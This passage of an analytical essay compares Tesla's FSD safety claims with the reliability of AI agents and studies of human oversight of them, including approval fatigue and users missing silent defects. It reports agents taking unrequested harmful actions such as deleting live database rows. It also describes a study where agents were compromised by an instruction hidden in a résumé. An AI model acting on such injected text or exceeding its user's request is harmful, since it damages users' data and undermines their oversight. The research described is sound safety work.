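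The senators' other concern was telemetry, the data cars automatically send to Tesla. A very violent crash can destroy the equipment that sends this data, and Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received none. Tesla acknowledges that damage or a poor connection can keep some events from being reported. Manually driven Teslas lose data too, so the ratio between the crash rates for supervised and manual driving may not change much, but the missing crashes are the most important to count. Tesla doesn't publish a separate rate for deaths. It says its cars' automatic reports don't record whether anyone died, but Koopman points out that Tesla has to report deaths to NHTSA and could check its own insurance records.

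The senators gave NHTSA until July 6 to say whether it had evaluated Tesla's claims. The agency does not appear to have published a reply. When Reuters asked about the statistics, NHTSA referred it to the Federal Trade Commission, which declined to comment.

### Why the federal crash reports do not settle it

Carmakers must report crashes to NHTSA, but not how many miles their cars drive. Outsiders can therefore count Tesla's crashes but can't calculate a crash rate. Lambert (*Tesla's record month*, 2026) found 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, the highest total for any month. Four were fatal. In November, Hill and Parkinson (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026) reported three more fatal crashes, using federal records that Tesla had partly redacted.

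If many more people were using FSD, we would expect a record month even if it was getting safer. Motorhead argues that FSD is getting less safe, because crashes have risen faster than miles. Tesla's driver-assistance systems were involved in 950 airbag crashes from January to September 2026, more than two and a half times as many as a year earlier. But Motorhead also found that the share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36 to 42 percent. City driving produces more crashes per mile, so this shift would raise the overall crash rate even if FSD had not become worse on any type of road.

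Comparing companies by their crash reports is also hard. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said in March that it was unfair to think Tesla's system worse because it has many reported crashes, since Tesla is much better at reporting them. In August 2025, however, NHTSA opened an inquiry into why Tesla had apparently not been reporting crashes promptly, according to the Associated Press.

### Easy miles and hard miles

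Drivers decide when to use FSD, and they often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic. Koopman also cites reports that FSD turns itself off in sun glare, a condition that is dangerous for human drivers too. If drivers drive the hardest miles themselves, FSD will look safer than manual driving even if it has no effect on safety.

Tesla has tried to control for this by comparing crash rates on similar roads. *Article 39*, a dossier supporting its application for European approval, compares Teslas on FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features. It reports that the major collision rate on FSD was 69 percent lower on main roads, 50 percent lower on urban collector streets and 40 percent lower on local streets. The reduction on highways was about 45 percent, according to EVWire.

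These results make it unlikely that the advantage comes only from using FSD on highways. But Tesla says it could not control for several factors across its fleet, including traffic density, weather, time of day and how complicated the situation was. It tells European regulators to treat the results as "observational associations" instead of causal estimates, but on its American safety page it calls the improvement "clear and undeniable".

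If FSD made no difference to safety, the miles people drove manually would have to be more than three times as risky as their FSD miles on main roads, but only 1.7 times as risky on local streets. Roads can differ by that much. Koopman cites Pennsylvania data in which ordinary state highways had 6.5 times as many deaths per mile as the state's turnpike. Tesla does not say exactly which roads it counts as highways.

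Drunk drivers who use FSD probably bias the figures against it. In *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren't actually safer* (Funk, 2026), Koopman says it is obvious that people are buying these systems to help them drive home drunk. A fair comparison would need to match those trips with unassisted drunk driving. The true benefit could be larger or smaller than Tesla's figures suggest, and Koopman thinks a fair comparison might even find FSD more dangerous.

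Tesla's first European sample is too small to help much. Tesla counted six collisions in 23.8 million kilometers of non-highway driving with FSD and said FSD was 2.8 times as safe as manual driving. Allowing only for chance, six collisions mean the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 7.6.

### What a lower crash rate would prove

Researchers who spoke to Reuters objected that Tesla compares people driving without FSD with people using it, rather than comparing the software alone with human drivers. This is a good objection to claims that the software is ready to drive unsupervised. It matters less for judging the harm from over-reliance, because a count of crashes on FSD includes crashes in which an inattentive driver missed the system's mistake.

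But a crash rate achieved with supervision cannot justify removing the supervision. In November 2025 Musk told shareholders, "We almost feel comfortable allowing people to text and drive", and said Tesla would decide after looking closely at the safety statistics. In those statistics, a crash that an attentive driver prevented counts as no crash. Two former Tesla employees who reviewed footage told Reuters they saw drivers take over at the last second after FSD failed to recognize pedestrians in crosswalks. A driver who was texting might have hit those pedestrians. The employees' job exposed them to the system's failures, so they cannot say how common these are. Six months after Musk's statement, Tesla still had not allowed texting.

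Tesla also argues in its European dossier that drivers remain attentive. In the seven seconds before 513 million lane changes on FSD, only 2.5 percent of drivers had received a warning from the monitoring system. But a driver who gets no warning may still not be watching, as the San Antonio crash showed.

### Convenience features and automatic braking

At the hearing on the two BlueCruise crashes, Homendy said hands-free systems "function primarily as convenience features rather than safety enhancements." She thought people relied on them too much and ended up looking at phones and screens, but she said automatic emergency braking, which the NTSB has long recommended, had proved effective at reducing deaths.

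Automatic braking can work without partial automation, while a person drives normally. It gives the driver much less reason to look away than partial automation does, because it does none of the routine steering. The figures for manually driven cars should also include any safety benefit from it, which is another reason to compare FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features.

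Homendy's statement carries weight because the NTSB has investigated several of these crashes in detail and has no commercial interest in the technology. But crash investigations cannot show how many crashes a system prevented. Koopman says IIHS has also concluded that features like FSD are for convenience, and he adds that insurers' data on injury and medical claims for Teslas is unimpressive.

Insurance claims are useful because Tesla does not collect them, but a brand's overall record is weak evidence of FSD's safety. Tesla's manually driven cars cover more than 30 billion miles a year in the United States, while its North American customers drove nearly 2 billion miles on FSD in 2025. If FSD halved crashes on those miles, about 6 percent of the total, overall crashes would fall by only about 3 percent. An insurer would need to compare similar cars with and without FSD, driven by similar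 people, to detect a change that small.

### The open federal inquiries

NHTSA is investigating whether FSD has specific defects, which could exist even if its average safety record is good. One inquiry concerns cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road, and the other concerns crashes in glare, fog and airborne dust.

| | Traffic violations | Poor visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 2025 | October 2024, upgraded in March 2026 |
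| Vehicles covered | 2,882,566 | 3,203,754 |
| Incidents | 58 at opening, later at least 80 | 9 |
| Crashes | 14 at opening | 9 |
| People injured | 23 at opening | 1 |
| Deaths | None at opening | 1 |

Many drivers in the first inquiry reported that the car gave no warning before doing something unexpected. 32cars.ru's *NHTSA widens investigation into Tesla's FSD after 80 traffic-law violations* reports the higher count, including 62 complaints from owners. Tesla told NHTSA in January 2026 that it still had 8,313 records to check by hand for possible violations, and the agency extended the deadline for those records to February 23.

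The second inquiry is further along. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) found that FSD, which relies entirely on cameras, either failed to detect that its cameras' view was impaired or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla thought a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led the company to under-report similar crashes. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* notes that the inquiry has been upgraded to the stage that usually comes before a recall.

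Nine crashes among millions of cars cannot show that FSD is more dangerous than a human driver, since people also crash in fog. But this kind of failure is the hardest to supervise, because the driver may not know that the system needs help. Investigations also don't always lead to recalls. On July 2, 2026, NHTSA closed one into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little danger, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

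Claims Journal still listed both FSD inquiries in September, and NHTSA does not appear to have closed either since. On the day it closed the braking inquiry, NHTSA asked Tesla for its monthly mileage since July 2024 on FSD, on Autopilot and under manual driving (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). Combined with the crash reports, those figures would let the agency calculate crash rates without relying on Tesla's definitions. Outsiders could do the same only if NHTSA published the figures.

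## What is claimed for AI agents and how reliably they work

Companies advertise AI agents as able to do a user's work, but tell the user in the terms of use to check that work and take responsibility for it, much as Tesla does with its drivers. The best agents now finish many jobs that would take a skilled person hours, but they still fail too often, and with too little warning, for most people to leave important work to them unchecked. The comparison with Tesla is weaker on timing, because Musk promised self-driving cars years too early, whereas most forecasts of AI progress have been too low.

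### Copilot's advertising and its terms of use

Microsoft calls its AI assistant "Copilot", a more modest name than "Autopilot" because it implies that somebody else is in command, although a real copilot is a qualified pilot who can land the plane alone. In terms of use that took effect in October 2025, Microsoft (2025) calls the consumer version "your personal AI companion" and says it can carry out "Actions", or automated tasks, on the user's behalf. Microsoft also says there that Copilot is "for entertainment purposes only", tells users to check its information before acting on it, declines to promise that it will work as intended, and makes users "solely responsible" for its Actions and their consequences.

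Android Authority contrasted that line with Microsoft's advertising, which suggested using Copilot to come up with new business strategies. The contrast may be a little unfair, because the terms generally don't cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Microsoft offers separately.

ITPro's *'That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today'* reports that Microsoft called the phrase "legacy language" from Copilot's early days as a search companion and promised to change it. But Microsoft had rewritten the terms in October 2025 and seems to have made the line stronger. Earlier versions described its services as "for entertainment purposes", without the "only". The same rewrite added the rules on Actions, so Microsoft was telling people not to rely on Copilot for important advice while setting out how Copilot could act for them.

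ITPro reports that the terms for xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic products also include warnings about errors, though they do not call the products entertainment. Anthropic, for example, warns that its model's "actions may not be error free". These warnings are accurate, but they apply equally to every task, so they don't help a user decide what to check. The general warning in Ford's manual had the same weakness.

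In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has treated exaggerated claims about AI as ordinary deceptive advertising. In February 2025 it finalized an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. Two months later it accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate, when testing had found it 53 percent accurate on general writing. The agency said Workado had built the detector's model for academic writing. Both companies' claims were easier to test than what a name like Copilot implies.

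### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The name is fairer than Full Self-Driving because people expect to supervise an intern.

OpenAI's data support the comparison with an intern. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may be the ones users would find hardest to check.

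In November, OpenAI (2026) published a second report under the same main title, estimating how often agents finished tasks without help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results.

| Time the task would take a person | Success rate in March 2026 | Success rate in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

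The rate for the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, but the mix of tasks also changed. Researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate, in which case the agents improved less than the table suggests. Tesla's crash figures have a similar problem, because drivers choose when to use FSD.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. A researcher who had spent a month letting an agent watch training runs would have good reason to trust it with that job, but almost no evidence about whether to trust it with inference code.

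OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgment and "AI slop", but in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have traded 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The two reactions are compatible, because an agent that fails half the time can still be very useful to an expert who can recognize the failures. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by the research organization Epoch AI, Owen's answer is an early "no".

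### Right once and right every time

AI models have an unusual mix of strengths and weaknesses, so their mistakes are hard to predict. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call the models "jagged" because they can match experts on many difficult tasks yet fail at some that most people find simple.

In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google measured how consistently models handle simple tasks. They wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions. One question is how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They put every question to each of 18 models six times, then used the results to estimate the chance that a model would answer a question correctly on a single try, and the chance that it would get a whole group right on all 16 tries, four at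 each question.

| Model and reasoning setting | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 94.9% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, highest | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, highest | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, highest | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, high | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The top five models scored 96 to 98 percent on a single try but averaged only 86 percent on consistency, which required all 16 answers to be right. Models differed much more on consistency than on a single try. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but more than 29 points behind on consistency. GPT-6.2 Astra lost 18 points of consistency on its low setting, which makes it reason less before answering. A user who tried each setting once would probably not notice the drop.

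If every try had an independent 3 percent chance of failing, a model would get all 16 right about 61 percent of the time (0.97^16 ≈ 0.61). The top models did better because each one's errors tended to fall on the same questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions it got wrong only sometimes. Occasional failures are worse for someone planning to stop supervising the agent, because a user can learn to avoid tasks that always fail, but an agent may pass a trial run and then fail at the same job the next day.

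These figures probably understate how reliable the models are on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. People without tools answered 91 percent of a sample of the final questions correctly, so the best models are at least as accurate as one person on a single try. The researchers did not test whether people could get all 16 right. About 73 percent of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images, so an agent that works with text may do better than one that has to read a screen.

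### Mistakes that are easy to miss

Kelly and colleagues also had an AI model classify the failures. It classed 40 percent as near misses, such as a count that was off by one. Models often expressed no doubt when they were wrong. Anthropic's models hedged in 39 percent of their failures, Google's in 14 percent and OpenAI's in 7 percent. A second AI model found somewhat fewer near misses and less hedging, but the same order among the companies.

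Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but most of these failures are not obvious. Someone skimming a spreadsheet would probably notice an empty column but not a total that was wrong by one. Refusals lowered Claude Opus 5.5's consistency by more than 4 points, but a user who comes back to one at least knows that the job is not done.

A 97 percent success rate is excellent for a person who reads every answer, since they can correct the other 3 percent. If the person does not check the answers, every mistake gets through, and the harm depends on how often the agent fails.

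Agents also work in many steps, and one bad step can ruin the rest. If a task has *n* steps and the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the whole task correctly with probability *p*^*n*.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | Almost never |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

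Real agents can do better than this when they notice and fix their mistakes. For instance, an agent can often catch errors in a program it has just written by running it. But the table shows why an agent that seems nearly perfect on short jobs can be unreliable on long ones, which are the jobs people most want to leave unattended. Kelly and colleagues cite research in which reliable completion dropped sharply as tasks got longer, and other research in which agents' consistency improved more slowly than their accuracy.

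An agent's reliability matters less when something other than the user can check the result. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from one of its models, many with formal proofs that a computer can verify. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts the next day and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. A reader can rely on a computer-checked proof without following every line, but somebody has to read an ordinary manuscript closely to catch such an error. Most of the work people give to agents, such as booking a trip or summarizing a contract, has no equivalent of a proof checker.

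### Most forecasts of AI were too low

The record of forecasts suggests that AI companies are not repeating Tesla's history of promising too much. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

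Todd was among those who underestimated AI's progress. He predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a computer-checked proof, found with the company's AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the Millennium Prize problems.

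Another forecast concerned reliability more directly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the longest tasks a model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long they would take a person. Most forecasters expected this to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. That is impressive progress, though an agent at that level still fails one in five tasks of that length. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the models' abilities are getting harder to measure.

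Leaders of AI companies were the main group that expected too much. Todd found that their predictions were only slightly early, and that someone who read "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have done well. Musk's dates for self-driving cars, by contrast, were off by years.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website by AI Forecast Ledger, grades prominent predictions. By September it had settled five and marked four as missed, including one that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. This is weak evidence about forecasts in general, because five is a tiny sample and the site deliberately picks the most prominent predictions. It also doesn't contradict Todd, since a prediction that comes true a year late still counts as a miss.

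A company can exaggerate what its product does now even if the technology is improving faster than almost anyone expected. Buyers have to use the current product, and if an agent deletes a file today, a forecast that proves right next year won't bring it back. Rapid progress also makes it harder to know how much to trust an agent. A researcher at OpenAI who learned in March how often agents needed help might have been checking some kinds of work too closely by October, but would still have had good reason to read every line of inference code.

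## Whether people keep checking an AI agent they have come to trust

An agent that fails rarely and without warning is safe to trust with important work only if somebody keeps checking it. Usage records show that as people gain experience with an agent, they stop approving each of its actions but interrupt it more often. In experiments, people supervising agents have missed many mistakes, often while sure that the work was right.

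### More auto-approve, but also more interruptions

Anthropic's Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software on the user's computer. In late 2025 and early 2026, it asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users in that period. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, which ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts.

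| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions run entirely on auto-approve | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets the rise in auto-approve as a change in how users supervise the agent rather than as growing carelessness. A user who is asked to approve each action rarely needs to interrupt, because refusing a prompt also stops the agent. Someone who has turned the prompts off has to watch and step in. These users interrupt more often, which Anthropic takes as a sign of "some form of active monitoring".

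But the same figures could appear if experienced users were no more watchful than new ones. Suppose people interrupt only when auto-approve is on, and all sessions have the same number of turns. New users would then interrupt 25 percent of their auto-approved turns (5 ÷ 20), and experienced users no more than 23 percent (9 ÷ 40). Interruptions would rise overall only because more sessions used auto-approve. This remains possible because Anthropic's figures combine sessions with and without auto-approve.

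Most interruptions don't seem to be about danger. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to give the agent missing technical context or correct it, and another 17 percent came when it was slow, stuck or doing too much. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a survey of 203 developers, where 65 percent stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, but only 34 percent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Interruptions are therefore decent evidence that people keep track of what the agent is doing, but weaker evidence that they would stop a harmful command in time.

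The Decoder, a technology news site, described the rise in interruptions as slight. The experienced users also used the product unusually often. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. People who use it that much may have been comfortable with auto-approve from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and that software is easier to test than most other work.

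People can also be right to supervise an agent less as it improves. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled among Anthropic staff, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude Code also stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though not necessarily at the right moments.

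When Anthropic's other customers built agents on its models, people had some involvement in 87 percent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people seem to supervise least where mistakes are hardest to spot. Anthropic argues that requiring a human to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the evidence on how people handle approval prompts gives it some support.

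### Why a 97 percent approval rate proves little

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93 percent and attributed it to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate can't show whether anyone is reading the prompts. Suppose 1 command in 10,000 is dangerous. A reviewer who refuses every dangerous command and nothing else approves 99.99 percent of commands, while someone who clicks "approve" without looking approves 100 percent.

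By that standard, a 97 percent approval rate is low. Users refuse about 300 of every 10,000 commands, presumably mostly because the command was unnecessary or not what they wanted.

Anthropic contrasts the approval rate with how users respond to Claude Code's plans for whole tasks, which they reject 39 percent of the time. This shows that users don't approve everything automatically. But a plan proposes what to build, so users may well want changes, whereas a command to list the files in a folder gives them little to object to.

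Users' settings are better evidence that they check less, because many people have chosen not to see the prompts at all. By June 2026, 62 percent of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Almost half of command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows every command beginning with "python" lets any Python program run, including one that deletes files.

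Even these users may read the finished work, or run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated space where it can do little damage. Clicking "don't ask again" also may not be a considered judgment. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that users may keep approving requests out of fatigue, so toolmakers should not treat repeated approvals as lasting preferences.

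### A dangerous command among the harmless ones

Anthropic tested whether people read permission prompts with 1,053 professional testers. A research vendor had hired them for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, the automated check that it was about to make the default.

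| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

The testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout.

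Human-factors researchers would expect this decline in people who had just seen dozens of harmless prompts, and drivers' attention slipped in a similar way over their first weeks with partial automation. Still, Anthropic does not say how many testers had seen 50 prompts before the planted one. If fast clickers got through more prompts, they would make up more of the late group, which may explain some of the decline.

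Anthropic ran this study to support a change to its own product, and announced the results and the change in the same post. The paid testers worked in a test environment without their own code or data, so they had nothing to lose by approving a command that would wipe a disposable machine, while stopping to investigate would take time. People working on their own projects probably do better than 13.6 percent.

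The testers should also have been more careful than ordinary users because they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. The planted command was blatant, whereas a real one may look like an ordinary part of the job. The exact percentage is therefore a poor guide to real work, but people who missed about six out of seven blatant commands are unlikely to catch subtle ones reliably.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had asked for it. In flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4 percent. Users chose their own mode and may have done different work in each, so the gap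 can't be attributed to the approval prompts alone. But the 6.3 percent figure does show that people also approve harmful actions when their own work is at stake.

Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. In its earlier post, it conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The advice to review high-stakes changes makes sense if people save their attention for a few important decisions, but it would work badly for someone who reviews the important command no more carefully than the 50 before it.

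### Developers who read the code but not the commands

Independent evidence suggests that people often approve commands without a close look in real work too. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64 percent of developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the proportion ranged from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for connecting to the internet or outside services.

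Many of these developers did review code carefully. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the rest. The difference could be due to chance. Reading the code afterwards is no substitute for checking a command before it runs, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

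Knowing the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice, 70 percent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more prompts. Developers whose software could cause physical or medical harm were also less careful than others with six of the seven types of action.

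The answers are self-reported, and some developers may not admit to careless habits or notice them. In the same survey, though, 57 percent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, and 63 percent rated at least half of ten supervision activities very demanding. Most agreed that nobody could keep up with an agent's code by reading it line by line.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had turned on auto-approve, often to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the request. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Like crash reports, these cases illustrate how failures happen without measuring how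 common they are.

Writing rules in advance may not solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, some of which went beyond what the user had asked for. According to a summary by Salerno and colleagues, the 113 participants either approved each action, had a model review the actions, or set standing rules beforehand. The rules stopped less of the unwanted activity than either alternative, and people explicitly approved most of the unwanted actions when the agent asked.

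### Mistakes that people miss while checking

People miss mistakes even when they are actively looking for them, so inattention is only part of the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use a coding agent to write six short programs each. Two of the agent's programs were correct. Two failed a built-in test, with a comment explaining what was wrong. The other two each contained a silent defect that the test did not catch. The researchers had told participants that passing the test did not guarantee correct code.

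Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, but its program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got with each defect.

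| What the participant did | Silent defects (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two in different ways. Nearly everyone did some checking, but many only reran an example or asked the agent whether its own code was right. In five cases, people had the evidence in front of them but didn't understand what it meant.

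Participants also had little sense of when they had failed. They rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they left in place. Experience with agents made no measurable difference to how many defects people fixed, but Python programming skill did. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. This gives some support to Bainbridge's worry about operators whose skills fade, since a programmer who lets an agent write everything may gradually lose the knowledge needed to check its work.

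The tasks were short and had no real consequences, and one participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. But two-thirds of the agent's programs were faulty, which should have made people more suspicious than a good agent would. Success also ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another, so the overall 39 percent is not a general rate at which people catch errors.

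The problem also occurs outside programming. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use an agent that browses the web. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated the youth ticket price because it couldn't find the real one. Only three of those six users noticed, and they still didn't reach the correct answer. Another participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent wasn't using the official website.

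In a second study by the same team, people often accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps looked reasonable. A sensible plan can still contain a wrong number, which a reader who approves of the plan may never check.

People's descriptions of their own habits are a poor guide to how often they check an AI agent's work. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, define over-reliance as something a person does, as distinct from how much they trust the system. In *Are You Sure?*, by Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), about 76 percent of 303 participants said they often checked AI output. They then worked with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised, for example by hiding a note in a job applicant's résumé to sway the agent's recommendation. With only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6 percent noticed anything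 unusual. Some had looked at the first few results and trusted the rest. People probably catch an agent's ordinary mistakes more often than this, because deliberate deception is harder to spot.

### What helps people notice

An obvious failure makes people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a program that had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. The second group contained only six people and the tasks differed, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the pattern holds, one failure in 100 tasks would do little to keep an agent's user alert.

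Feedback may have a more lasting effect. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants which of their programs had been wrong. Participants then fixed 51 percent of silent defects, up from 28 percent, mainly because they recognized more of them, though practice may explain some of the gain. Users of real agents rarely get such feedback, since a mistake they missed may not surface for months. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found a related pattern among 73 agent users, who considered a type of failure easier to notice if they had met it before. They also thought more severe failures were harder to notice.

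A clearer display can help people spot an agent's errors faster without helping them catch more of them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned their agent's display to list the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 new participants, people who spotted a wrong answer did so in about 230 seconds on average, down from 271. Overall accuracy rose only from 72.9 to 77.1 percent. The published figures imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that accuracy rose because they stopped rejecting right answers. When people accepted a wrong answer, their confidence was higher with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6). The green check marks beside each requirement may have reassured them, even when the agent had wrongly marked a requirement as met.

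Warnings help somewhat if they interrupt people. In the study by Li and colleagues, 20 percent of people noticed a problem when a reminder accompanied every response, and 25 percent did when an alert interrupted them at a suspicious response. Technical experts did no better than other people. The paper gives conflicting sizes for these groups, so the exact differences are unreliable, but most people missed the problem even with the alert. An alert like this also requires another system to detect the suspicious response first.

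The most promising results come from telling people what an action will do. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 approval decisions each. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send "report.csv", a harmless-looking file that contained the raw invoice data. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

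| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same information, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

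People approved fewer than half as many unsafe actions with the best prompt as with the ordinary one. Most of the improvement came from giving them more information. The further gain from organizing that information around the consequence could be due to chance. People also refused slightly more of the safe actions, so some of the improvement may come from people being more cautious in general.

Half of the requests in this experiment were unsafe, which gave the volunteers a reason to read closely. Real users see mostly harmless requests, and a detailed prompt can become as easy to ignore as a short one. It also takes longer to read. At these speeds, 100 approvals would take about 27 minutes with the ordinary prompt and 55 with the best one. The extra time may be worthwhile for a few serious decisions a day, but users who already turn off short prompts are unlikely to read 100 long ones.

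## How far the lessons from driving apply to AI agents

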